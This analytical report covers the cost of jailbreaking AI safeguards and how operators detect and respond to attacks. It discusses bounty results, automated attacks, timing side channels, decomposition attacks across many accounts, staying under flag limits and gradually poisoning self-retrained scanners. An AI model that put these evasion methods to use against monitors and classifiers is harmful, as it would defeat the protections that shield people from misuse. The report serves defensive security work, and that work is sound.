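The company moved further towards disclosure because of its experience with the hidden safeguard on Fable 5. The software developer Willison quoted its announcement that requests flagged by that safeguard would also return a reason. An operator could perhaps compromise by giving detailed reasons only to vetted customers and a uniform refusal to everyone else. That would protect against anonymous attackers, but legitimate new customers would not be told why their requests were refused.

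Refusals with the same wording can still arrive at different times. An input scanner can block a request before the model starts writing, whereas an output scanner has to wait for some of the answer. Scanners also differ in speed. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest running a request through every stage even after an earlier one has flagged it.

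Running the later stages on exchanges that the input scanner has flagged adds little computation if every harmless exchange already goes through every stage. If the input scanner flagged 0.1% of 10 million exchanges a day, the model would write 10,000 answers that nobody will read, and the output scanner would check them.

Streaming is a bigger problem, because users who watch the answer appear can see it stop, however the refusal is worded. To hide this, the operator would have to hold back each answer until the output scanner had finished checking it. Someone who could have started reading after one second might then wait 20 seconds for a long answer, and every user would face that delay, not only the few whose requests a scanner flags.

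### The conflict with cascades

Running every stage on every exchange would also give up the compute savings that make good scanners practical. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe escalates only about 5.5% of exchanges, so running the external scanner on all of them would multiply that scanner's work by about 18.

An operator could keep the cascade and run the remaining stages only on exchanges it has already decided to block. This would hide which stage blocked a request, but not whether the probe escalated an exchange that the system then allowed. If escalation causes a noticeable delay, an attacker could learn which requests the probe escalates without triggering a refusal. The delay may be barely noticeable if the external scanner runs while the model is still generating its response, so the size of this leak depends on the design.

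A system can instead delay its faster responses rather than do unnecessary work. This saves computing but makes the service slower. *Mirage* (2026) measured this trade-off for a different leak, in which response times reveal whether a system has recently processed similar text. Slowing every response to match the slowest raised the response time for harmless requests that could reuse earlier work from about 44 to 476 milliseconds. A small allowance of undelayed responses brought the time back to 44 milliseconds, but in theory exposed slightly more information.

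The operator could also escalate some exchanges at random. If it sent 10% of the unsuspicious ones to the external scanner, that scanner's work would rise a little less than threefold instead of 18-fold, and most of the slower exchanges would be random picks. An attacker could average out this noise by repeating a request, but that would take more queries.

### Limiting what attackers can learn elsewhere

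An attacker who can practise on a similar system can avoid blind search, even if the layers are kept perfectly secret. Suppose a method that works on a stand-in for each of three layers has a 10% chance of working on the real one. If those chances are independent, one combination in 1,000 gets through all three, so the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on the live system instead of a billion, without ever learning which layer blocked them. McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack needed at most 40 requests to the target per question, so they expect an operator's monitoring to be less likely to catch it.

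They recommend restricting access to scanners and similar ones by not releasing their weights or selling access to them as separate moderation services. This disadvantages other developers who use those services to protect their own products, and researchers who study them.

Their own experiment suggests this measure has limits. They developed the transferred attack on scanners built from Alibaba's Qwen3 and used it against scanners built from Google's Gemma 2. The practice scanners also had much simpler instructions. Even if Google had kept Gemma 2 entirely private, the attackers could still have practised in the same way, although choosing which versions to use would have been harder.

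McKenzie and colleagues also suggest training scanners on private data, or building them from a model that isn't public. Large AI companies already have private models, and Anthropic built a scanner from one of its own, Claude Haiku 4.5. Most smaller operators don't, so they would have to rely on private data alone. The STACK experiment tested neither measure, because both of its scanner families used public models with only written instructions. Its 33% figure therefore doesn't measure how much an operator would gain by training its own scanner.

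## What has it cost to break strong safeguards in tests?

McKenzie and colleagues spent about $1,000 on computing for their main attack on layered safeguards, not counting the work of tuning it. Other testers count hours worked, requests sent, or serious attacks found per thousand requests. A defence can be hard to break by one of these measures and easy by another.

### Hours, queries, dollars and success rates

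Some testers report the total person-hours for everyone who took part, and others report how long the successful person needed. If 100 people each spend 20 hours and one of them finds a jailbreak, the total is 2,000 hours, but the successful person needed only 20. If all 100 were equally skilled, that person was lucky, and the next attacker should expect to need about 2,000 hours. If the successful person was far better than the rest, another attacker of the same ability might need only 20. Reporting only the successful person's time leaves out everyone who gave up, so it makes an attack look quicker than it would be for a typical tester.

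The number of queries matters most to an operator that watches for suspicious accounts, because each query leaves a record and many trigger a scanner. It is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, since a person might spend an afternoon writing 20 careful requests while a program can send thousands in an hour.

Dollar figures usually cover only billed expenses, such as model fees or rented chips, and tend to leave out the wages of the people who designed the attack. Companies also pay rewards, called bounties, for reports of successful attacks, but the company sets the amount, so it doesn't measure what the attack cost.

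Measuring successes per thousand queries adjusts for some systems receiving more attacks than others. However, the rate falls if testers send more hopeless requests, even when the defence is no stronger. For example, ten successes in 100,000 queries is 0.1 per thousand, but if a script sends another 900,000 useless requests, the rate drops to 0.01.

These measures can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, because how much each one matters depends on the attacker. Suppose a specialist finds a jailbreak in 30 hours with 500 queries, and a program finds one overnight with 500,000. The specialist's method suits an attacker whose account the operator would close after a few hundred flags, while the program suits one who has no expertise, if they have a copy of it and the operator isn't monitoring them.

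### Anthropic's first bounty and its public demonstration

Anthropic ran two early tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the scanners it places around Claude. Participants found a universal jailbreak in only one of the tests. People often confuse the two, partly because both involved rewards and thousands of hours of work.

In the earlier test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, 183 of them actively took part over two months.

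Sharma and colleagues' average estimate for this test was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based it on usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports. The figure usually given for the test, "over 3,000 hours", is the low end of that estimate.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as a strategy that got answers to all ten questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, nobody got answers to more than six. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the test shows what an operator can achieve when it disregards both problems.

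One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but the researchers then found a bug in the surrounding software that let participants receive up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the output scanner had flagged an answer. They attributed the success to this bug and not to the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a customer who wants to know how hard the whole product is to break should still count this success, because an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed.

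For a week in February 2025, Anthropic's public demonstration let anyone try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The system held for five days, but over the last two days, four people got detailed answers to all eight questions.

Anthropic decided that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It judged a second participant's jailbreak borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the method for some other questions. It decided that the other two didn't qualify. Participants spent 3,700 hours per success if only the first counts, 1,850 if the borderline one counts too, and 925 if all four count. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, about $15 per hour of participants' time.

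The absence of a universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours of testing is only weak evidence that the prototype was harder to break than the system in the demonstration. If the prototype had been just as easy to break, with one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, that much testing would still have found none about 28% of the time.

Participants in the demonstration could also use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slower and much more dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as weaknesses emerged. However, participants in the demonstration spent only about 11 hours each on average, compared with about 26 in the bounty.

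Anthropic also ran a static test of an improved version with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This result is consistent with only one universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats, because it is much easier to find a prompt that gets one harmful answer than a method that gets eight.

### Four versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues later used bounties to compare four versions of the system. As before, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack that got detailed enough answers to at least six of them counted as high-risk, and one that got answers to all eight counted as universal.

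The last-generation system scanned requests and answers separately, and the exchange system scanned them together. The two-stage system added a first scanner that used less compute. The production system replaced that first scanner with a probe. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results, with rates converted to successes per million queries.

| System | High-risk attacks | Queries | High-risk attacks per million queries | Universal attacks in the bounty | Reported discovery time |
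|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal attacks |
| Exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal attack |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 33 hours on average for high-risk attacks |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The newer systems were probably harder to break. Testers found eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries across all of them, whereas the previous generation's rate would have produced about 19.

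The evidence for any single step is much weaker because the counts are small. At the last generation's rate, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk attacks on the production system on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the two-stage system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, but one person may send hundreds of variations on the same idea, which makes the rates even less certain.

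The production system's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total. They succeeded once, so a 95% interval for the long-run average time per high-risk attack runs from about 300 to about 69,000 hours. An operator could reasonably conclude that most people would need more than a few days to break the system, but couldn't reliably estimate the average time per attack.

#### What the discovery times mean

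The discovery times for the last-generation and exchange systems cover only universal attacks, while those for the other two systems cover high-risk attacks. Participants reported most or all of these times themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems, at 30 hours. But testers found only one high-risk attack on it, so its minimum is the time that one attack took. A system with 13 successful attacks would usually have a shorter minimum even if attack times on both systems came from the same distribution, because it has more chances to include a quick one.

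The average is a little more informative, and it shows no clear improvement. High-risk attacks on the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the one attack on the production system.

#### Changes to the bounty

Anthropic changed the rules between campaigns. For the two-stage and production systems, it raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading rubrics, for practice. It also removed the credit limit on participants' attempts.

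Some of these changes could make a system look stronger than it is. Smaller rewards for partial attacks gave people less reason to report a method that got answers to six questions, and unlimited access may have encouraged them to send more queries for each success. Other changes helped the attackers, especially the practice questions. Many attackers were probably also more experienced by then. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* said in May 2025 that participants in a finished bounty would move on to a new one for Claude Opus 4. It is unclear whether these effects cancel out.

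The fairest comparisons are between systems tested under the same rules, but those are also inconclusive. The production and two-stage systems shared the new rules, and chance could easily explain the difference between them. The last-generation and exchange systems shared the old rules. At the last-generation system's rate, testers would have found an average of 4.2 high-risk attacks on the exchange system, but they would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance.

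The systems also protected different models. The last-generation scanners protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Opus 4, and the production system protected Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model matters much when comparing the last-generation and exchange systems, because in earlier work the classifiers provided most of the protection.

Another possible explanation is that some versions blocked more. The production system refused 0.050% of real traffic, compared with 0.036% for the two-stage system. Blocking more can't explain the improvement over the last generation, which refused 0.073%. Even if the production system was no harder to break than the last generation, it gave Anthropic similar protection with scanners that needed only 3.5% as much computing.

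#### Who took part, and who judged them

An attack may cost less than the reward offered for it, even if nobody claims the reward. If one participant had found a universal jailbreak of the production system and won the full $35,000, the reward would have averaged about $20 for each of the 1,736 hours that all participants spent. Many skilled attackers can earn more than that elsewhere with less risk of going unpaid, so some may never have entered and others may have stopped early. Someone planning a serious attack could have much stronger reasons to continue.

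Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it chose the questions, set the rewards and decided which attacks qualified. Its results are still useful, partly because it published several unfavorable ones.

One of these is in a footnote about the two-stage system. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak of it, but experts working outside the bounty found more than one. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools, but don't give the hours or the number of queries. The zeros in the table therefore mean only that bounty participants found no universal jailbreak. The experts' success also makes the production system's zero less reassuring, because that system was tested less than the two-stage version and by the same kind of participants.

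### The price of an automated attack

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported an automated attack whose only feedback was whether each query was flagged. It succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers, as deployed in November 2025, for about $330 and 660,000 queries, and against GPT-5's input classifier for about $210 and 800,000 queries.

Those prices exclude most of the work. The attack took months to develop, and the team used accounts that were exempt from bans. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

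This case shows why hours and queries aren't interchangeable measures. Testers of Anthropic's production system averaged about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, 660,000 queries would have taken about 5,800 hours, more than three times as long as their whole campaign. A program can send that many for the price of a cheap phone. But a person who finds a jailbreak after 30 hours at the testers' pace has sent only about 3,400 queries, which gives the operator far less to notice.

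Development costs also fall more heavily on the first user than on later ones. If a team spends $60,000 in wages on a method that then costs $330 to run, its first success costs $60,330. If the method works on ten systems, the average falls to $6,330 per system, and someone who obtains the finished program pays only the $330. The price of this kind of attack therefore depends on whether the attacker has to invent the method, reproduce it from a description or just run it. The UK AISI team withheld some details and released no code, so most would-be users can't just run the finished program.

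The result is consistent with Anthropic's claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak of its production system. Cunningham and colleagues began their trial of that system on real traffic in December 2025, a few days after the date of the classifiers that Davies and colleagues attacked, so the attack probably succeeded against an earlier version. Anthropic's bounty also didn't require participants to use automated methods, so we can't tell from it how the production system would have fared against an automated attack like this one.

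### How long experts take

UK AISI has tested safeguards from several companies, so its figures are useful for comparing systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. The government's announcement of that report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, but that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable.

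A 40-fold increase in the time needed to break the safeguards is a large improvement, but it only raises the time from ten minutes to just under seven hours. A determined attacker can find that much time in a weekend.

The time experts need to break safeguards also depends on the provider. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, Xander Davies of UK AISI said it ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. An industry average would hide this range. An attacker who doesn't mind which model they use will choose the easiest one to break that is good enough for the task.

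Results from 2026 suggest that experts could still break the safeguards of some of the strongest models within a working day. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

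Penligent, a security company, summarises similar findings from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, and developed some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and fixed the specific attacks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

In the same system card, *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI reports that it had spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. At the roughly $2 an hour that McKenzie and colleagues paid for their chips, that would cost about $1.4 million. OpenAI probably paid a different price, and its search may have found many weaknesses that outsiders would otherwise have used. But a search of this size can still miss a jailbreak that an expert finds in an afternoon.

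These times are much shorter than the 30 hours that the attack on Anthropic's production system took, but that doesn't show that Anthropic's system was several times stronger. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 results concern cyberattacks, while Anthropic's bounties covered weapons. Harmful cyber requests are harder for scanners to identify, because network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The government testers were also full-time specialists who had worked with most of the leading companies for about two years. The six-hour figure doesn't include that experience, and the $330 figure doesn't include the research behind the automated attack.

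The results also seem to conflict with FAR.AI's leaderboard, where testers did not break GPT-5.6 Sol but broke two other models for under $300 each. One likely reason is that UK AISI attacked pre-launch versions, and OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks by release. Another is that the two groups used different attackers and budgets. When testers fail to break a model, the result applies only to the effort they made.

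Some newer figures measure refusals instead of costs. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets through has fallen from 41% to 8.5%. If every prompt took the same effort to write and had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average instead of two or three. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how long the prompts took to write. To estimate the cost of an attack, an operator would also need to record the testers' time.

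### What a jailbreak costs in ability

Disguising a request so that a scanner won't recognise it can make the model's answers less accurate, even when the attack succeeds, because the model often has to work with the disguise too.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on the last generation of classifiers. They gave Claude Opus 4 the questions in GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of PhD-level biology, chemistry and physics. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about 85%.

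Errors add up over a long project. Suppose someone needs correct answers to five questions, each as hard as a typical GPQA question, and can't check any of them. If the errors are independent, they get all five right 22% of the time with the normal model, 3% under the milder attack and 0.4% under the more damaging one. This matters most for the people Sharma and colleagues are mainly worried about, who lack the expertise to recognise a wrong answer. An expert, who needs the model less, could ask several times and discard the mistakes.

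The graders in Anthropic's bounties take some of this loss into account by comparing the details in an answer with those an unprotected model would give. An attack that makes the model's answers much worse may therefore fail even if it gets past every scanner. However, an answer needs only half the expected details to pass, and one with most of them can still contain a mistake that would ruin the work. So two attacks that both count as high-risk may differ a lot in how much they would help someone.

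The value of a jailbreak also depends on what the attacker could get without it. If an openly released model with no scanners scores 60% on the same questions, an attacker gains nothing on questions of that kind from a jailbreak that leaves Opus 4 at 49%, however little time or money it took. A safeguard can therefore succeed in this limited sense without stopping every attack, as long as it makes the protected model less useful to attackers than the best unprotected alternative. That becomes easier as open models improve, but the safeguard then also prevents less harm.

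Operators can't rely on this loss as a safeguard, because it varies so much between attacks. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can probably find methods that do less damage. The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 may already be an example. Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, these jailbreaks supported long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive security.

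## Can defenders respond fast enough to keep an advantage?

Most tests leave a defence unchanged until the attackers finish. The operator of a live service can change its defences at any time. Attackers can learn from failed attempts, but the operator can also study the records of those attempts.

Sethi and colleagues distinguish delaying attacks from shortening the time an operator needs to notice them and recover. These aims can conflict. A very strict classifier is harder to evade, but an attack that does evade it has to closely resemble legitimate traffic, so the operator will struggle to spot it or to train a new classifier against it.

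An operator has four main ways to respond to an attack:

| Response | What the operator needs | How soon it takes effect | Cost to harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for related attempts | Records of many requests and a way to link them | During the attack, if the monitoring runs live | False alarms and less privacy |
| Restrict an account | Several flags on one customer | Right after the last flag | Some innocent customers lose access |
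| Retrain or replace a scanner | Examples of the attack | After training and checks for false positives | New kinds of false positives |
| Change the configuration | A tested alternative | At once, if the alternative is ready | Requests that used to work may fail |

### How long does an attack have to last?

Fast patching can deter an attack that the operator couldn't have prevented, by making it unprofitable. Suppose an attack costs F dollars to find and earns v dollars per use, and the attacker uses it r times a day. The attacker profits only if the attack works for more than F/(v·r) days. If F is $20,000, v is $10 and r is 100, the attack earns $1,000 a day and breaks even after 20 days. If the operator patches it within 10 days, the attacker loses at least $10,000.

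Heavier use shortens the break-even time but also gives the operator more to notice. Suppose the operator notices an attack after N uses and then needs P days to deploy a patch. The attack lasts N/r + P days and earns this much in total:

v(N + rP)

If N is 500 and P is 5, an attacker who uses the method 100 times a day can keep using it for 10 days and earns $10,000. At 1,000 uses a day, the method lasts only 5.5 days, but the attacker earns $55,000. To make the faster attack unprofitable, the operator would have to patch it within a day and a half of noticing it.

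Patch quality also matters, because if a patch blocks only the exact method the operator saw, the attacker may be able to find a variant for $2,000. The attacker would then lose $10,000 in the first 10-day round but make $8,000 in each later one, and be ahead by the end of the third.

The model fails for an attacker who needs only one success. Someone who wants a single set of weapon instructions, or one company's customer database, gets the full value from the first use, so a patch the next morning makes no difference. A long project falls in between. If an attacker needs help for 30 days and each method lasts 10, they need three methods instead of one, which could raise their costs from $20,000 to $60,000.

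### Restricting accounts after repeated flags

An operator can act on a customer's earlier attempts even if its scanners miss the one that finally works. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Gandalf the Red*, using an online game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. They assigned players at random to different models and types of application, and varied the order of the defences. In just over five weeks, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions, each covering one player's attempts at one level.

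The defences included a check for particular words, a separate model that judged each exchange, and stricter instructions to the main model. Pfister and colleagues found that ending each session after three flags would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all of these defences, because the players had set them off so often before succeeding.

However, the researchers applied the rule to sessions they had already recorded, so players faced no penalty and had no reason to be careful or switch accounts. The effect on harmless users is also uncertain. Pfister and colleagues estimated it from artificial sessions, built at random from 60 borderline prompts written to trigger false alarms.

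Such a limit can be harsh on legitimate customers over a long period. If a scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests at random, a customer who sends 1,000 requests has an 8% chance of getting at least three flags. A toxicologist whose requests are flagged 5% of the time has an 88% chance of getting that many after 100 requests. An operator can reduce this problem by counting only recent flags. At the 0.1% rate, a customer who sends 20 requests in a day has about a one-in-a-million chance of three flags that day. But a patient attacker can then stay under the limit by spreading failed attempts over several weeks.

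Attackers can also practise on similar systems before they approach the real one. Suppose the operator flags every failed attempt and closes an account at the third flag. An attacker whose method works 5% of the time has a 14% chance of success before losing the account. If practice elsewhere has raised the method's success rate to 50%, the chance is 88%. Using ten accounts instead of one would raise the chance for the 5% method from 14% to 79%.

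Account limits are most effective against attacks that need much trial and error on the live system. The automated attack by Davies and colleagues sent 660,000 queries to Anthropic's classifiers from accounts that were exempt from bans. If the classifiers had flagged half of those queries and Anthropic had closed each account after 50 flags, the attack would have used up 6,600 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts would have cost $33,000, compared with $330 for the queries.

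Some groups can obtain accounts on that scale. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to collect its models' answers and train a competing model. Needing that many accounts would not by itself stop a well-funded group, though it might stop an individual.

### Looking for patterns across requests

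An attacker can divide a harmful project into questions that each look harmless. Judging each exchange alone can't catch this, so Davies and colleagues recommend adding batch-level monitoring, which looks for attack patterns across many queries or accounts.

Detection is easiest when all the questions come from the same account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the chance of ranking a random harmful user above a random harmless one was 86%, compared with 71% when it judged single requests. A smaller scanner trained for the task improved only from 76% to 79%. Attackers could still weaken the method by mixing in many harmless requests, which raised the false-positive rate considerably.

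Adding up suspicion across messages also fails when each message raises very little. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that accumulates harm scores over a conversation. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 829. Even if every alarm was correct, it missed about two-thirds of the jailbreaks, because the individual messages scored much like ordinary ones.

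#### Linking different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for cyberattacks that a group of AI agents has split across several accounts. The monitor scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether to block the current one. The monitor runs before the user gets an answer, but it adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

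With 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks. A standard monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. That is a useful improvement, but both monitors wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations, or 147,000 out of 10 million. Anthropic's production system refuses about 0.05% of traffic, so a large service would need a much lower false-positive rate. Brown and Bhargav's team also found that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack.

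Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings then spent two months attacking successive versions, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They found they could scatter related requests among different groups by describing the same task in different words, so the researchers changed the grouping method. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed for, because testers kept reusing variations of the same idea after switching accounts. Someone who develops a jailbreak on the live service may therefore reveal it before it works.

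Splitting a task across separate sessions doesn't always help the attacker. In *Magnet* (2026), it reduced refusals overall but did not meaningfully raise the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

#### When the accounts look like everyone else's

A better monitor can't always solve the problem. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, consider an attacker who sends each part of a task from a different account and combines the answers privately. No analysis of the operator's records can distinguish this attacker from several unconnected customers sending the same requests, because the only difference is what happens to the answers afterwards.

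Account age may still help an operator spot attacks if most harmless requests of this kind come from long-standing customers and the attacker has to use new accounts. The operator can then restrict new accounts without inconveniencing many people. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work against an attacker who makes one attempt with a fixed plan. But if the attacker can keep retrying, their chance of success approaches certainty as long as the operator keeps its rate of refusing harmless requests fixed and low.

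The researchers tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task the defences hadn't encountered, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time within two attempts.

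These results are compatible with the success of Brown and Bhargav's monitor, which worked because the parts of each attack resembled one another more than they resembled ordinary traffic. Sun and colleagues instead matched the attacker's requests with harmless ones. Real attacks probably range between these extremes. Sun and colleagues suggest that operators verify identities, make new accounts costly, or control how customers can use the answers, though the first two measures would also burden honest new customers.

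#### Patient attackers

Khilar, an independent researcher, studied attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts. This is a different kind of misuse, but the operator faces the same problem of linking accounts by what they ask. The best monitor caught straightforward campaigns in every test week, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks that had no campaign. When the campaign grew slowly while the monitor was being trained on normal traffic, detection fell from 98% of weeks to 32%.

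The campaigns in these tests also involved an unusually large share of the monitored accounts, at least 14%. Khilar found no usable monitor for campaigns involving 2.5% of accounts or fewer, which would be up to 2,500 accounts on a service with 100,000.

An attacker who behaves more like an ordinary customer gains time, even if they don't become invisible. Khilar gives this approximation for the average number of weeks that the best possible test needs:

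weeks ≈ ln(1/α)/D

Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, and D measures how much the monitor's weekly scores differ with and without the campaign. If α is 1% and D is 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. Halving D doubles that to about 18 weeks. Both are far longer than the 20 days the $20,000 attack takes to break even.

The operator can also test its suspicions. Khilar proposes slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged 82–98% of legitimate teams that switch to backup accounts. A test of 12 one-week periods also takes about three months.

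### Learning from a few examples

Once an operator knows about an attack, it can train its scanner to recognise similar ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six types of jailbreak against three language models protected by an input scanner. The researchers gave the defender as few as one successful example of each type. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per type, each with a different request, and the researchers retrained the scanner on these and on harmless requests.

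After one example of each type, new jailbreaks of the same types succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Modified versions that the scanner hadn't trained on succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Across both kinds of test, the average attack success rate was 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with them. The researchers adjusted the scanner's threshold to avoid extra refusals, and refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

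The modified versions are the better guide to whether a patch will last, because real attackers change a method that has stopped working. But Peng and colleagues chose the modifications in advance, so this was still a static test. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the operator responds may be able to exploit that response. They also assume that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. They say rapid response may not be enough if a single answer could cause serious harm.

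*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) later tested retraining over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A scanner trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the scanner weekly on its own verdicts, without new human labels, reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

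With weekly updates, the next update would come an average of three or four days after a new jailbreak appears, well within the 10 days of the lifetime example. But retraining on the scanner's own labels helps only if the scanner already recognises most new attacks. If it classifies an unfamiliar attack as harmless, the next version trains on that mistake. Piet and colleagues found that the method works when jailbreaks change gradually and fails on completely new ones. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to beat the scanner. An attacker might be able to introduce a new method slowly and train the scanner to classify it as normal.

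To find new attacks, the same team separated each suspected jailbreak from its original question and tried it on other questions known to be harmful. If a model answered those too, the suspected jailbreak was probably real. The test missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, so it is better suited to finding cases for human reviewers than to blocking users automatically.

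Neither study measured how long a company takes to notice an attack, reproduce it, retrain a scanner, check for false positives and deploy the new version. After Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a scanner that stops nearly all uses of the reported technique but also interrupts ordinary coding more often. A company in a hurry will have less time to find and reduce such false positives.

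### Changing the configuration

An operator can also switch to a different set of safeguards before it understands an attack. Sethi and colleagues describe an older design that divides an input's features into groups, trains a classifier on each group and follows a schedule to select which one to use. Earlier researchers found that selecting at random gave the best protection. This work was on simple classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

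The benefit of changing scanners depends on how many weaknesses they share. Suppose an operator installs a new scanner every week and an attack that works on one has a 10% chance of working on the next. The attack then keeps working for about 1.1 weeks on average. If the chance is 80%, it works for five weeks on average, which is long enough to make the $20,000 attack profitable.

Reusing old scanners gives less protection than introducing new ones. If an operator cycles through five scanners, using one each week, an attack that works on only one of them works one week in five. An attacker who needs constant access to make money loses 80% of their income, but one who needs a single answer can wait for a week when the attack works.

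Frequent changes are also a nuisance for customers. A hospital that has tested its software with one configuration may find that a medical question that worked in testing fails a week later. The operator also has to check every alternative for false positives, so five good scanners cost a lot more to maintain than one.

### Who moves last?

Every attack on a live hosted chatbot goes through the operator's computers. The operator can install a new scanner for all customers at once, and nobody can keep using the service with the old one. If attackers need access for weeks, the operator can respond repeatedly before they finish.

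The operator can't take back an answer, though. If the attacker needs only one, closing the account and patching the scanner after they receive it can protect against later attackers but not against this one. So live monitoring is more valuable than a quick patch when a single answer is dangerous.

Defenders have a harder time responding to prompt injection if the attacker can buy the same product as the victim and practice on it. If the product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor still receives the practice attempts, but they come from an account that attacks only itself, so they may look like a customer's security tests. Nothing links them to the future victim. If the whole product runs on the attacker's machine, the vendor may receive no record of the practice.

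A limit of three flags does little against the real attack, which may arrive only once. Closing the account it reaches would also punish the victim. Pfister and colleagues' results don't cover this case because they studied attackers who send messages to the model directly.

An attacker who has finished practising can also hit many victims at once. Suppose the attacker in the lifetime model sends 10,000 successful injections a day, each worth $10. If the vendor notices after 500 injections and needs one more day to deploy a patch, the attacker earns $105,000. Taking 10 days to patch would be far too slow.

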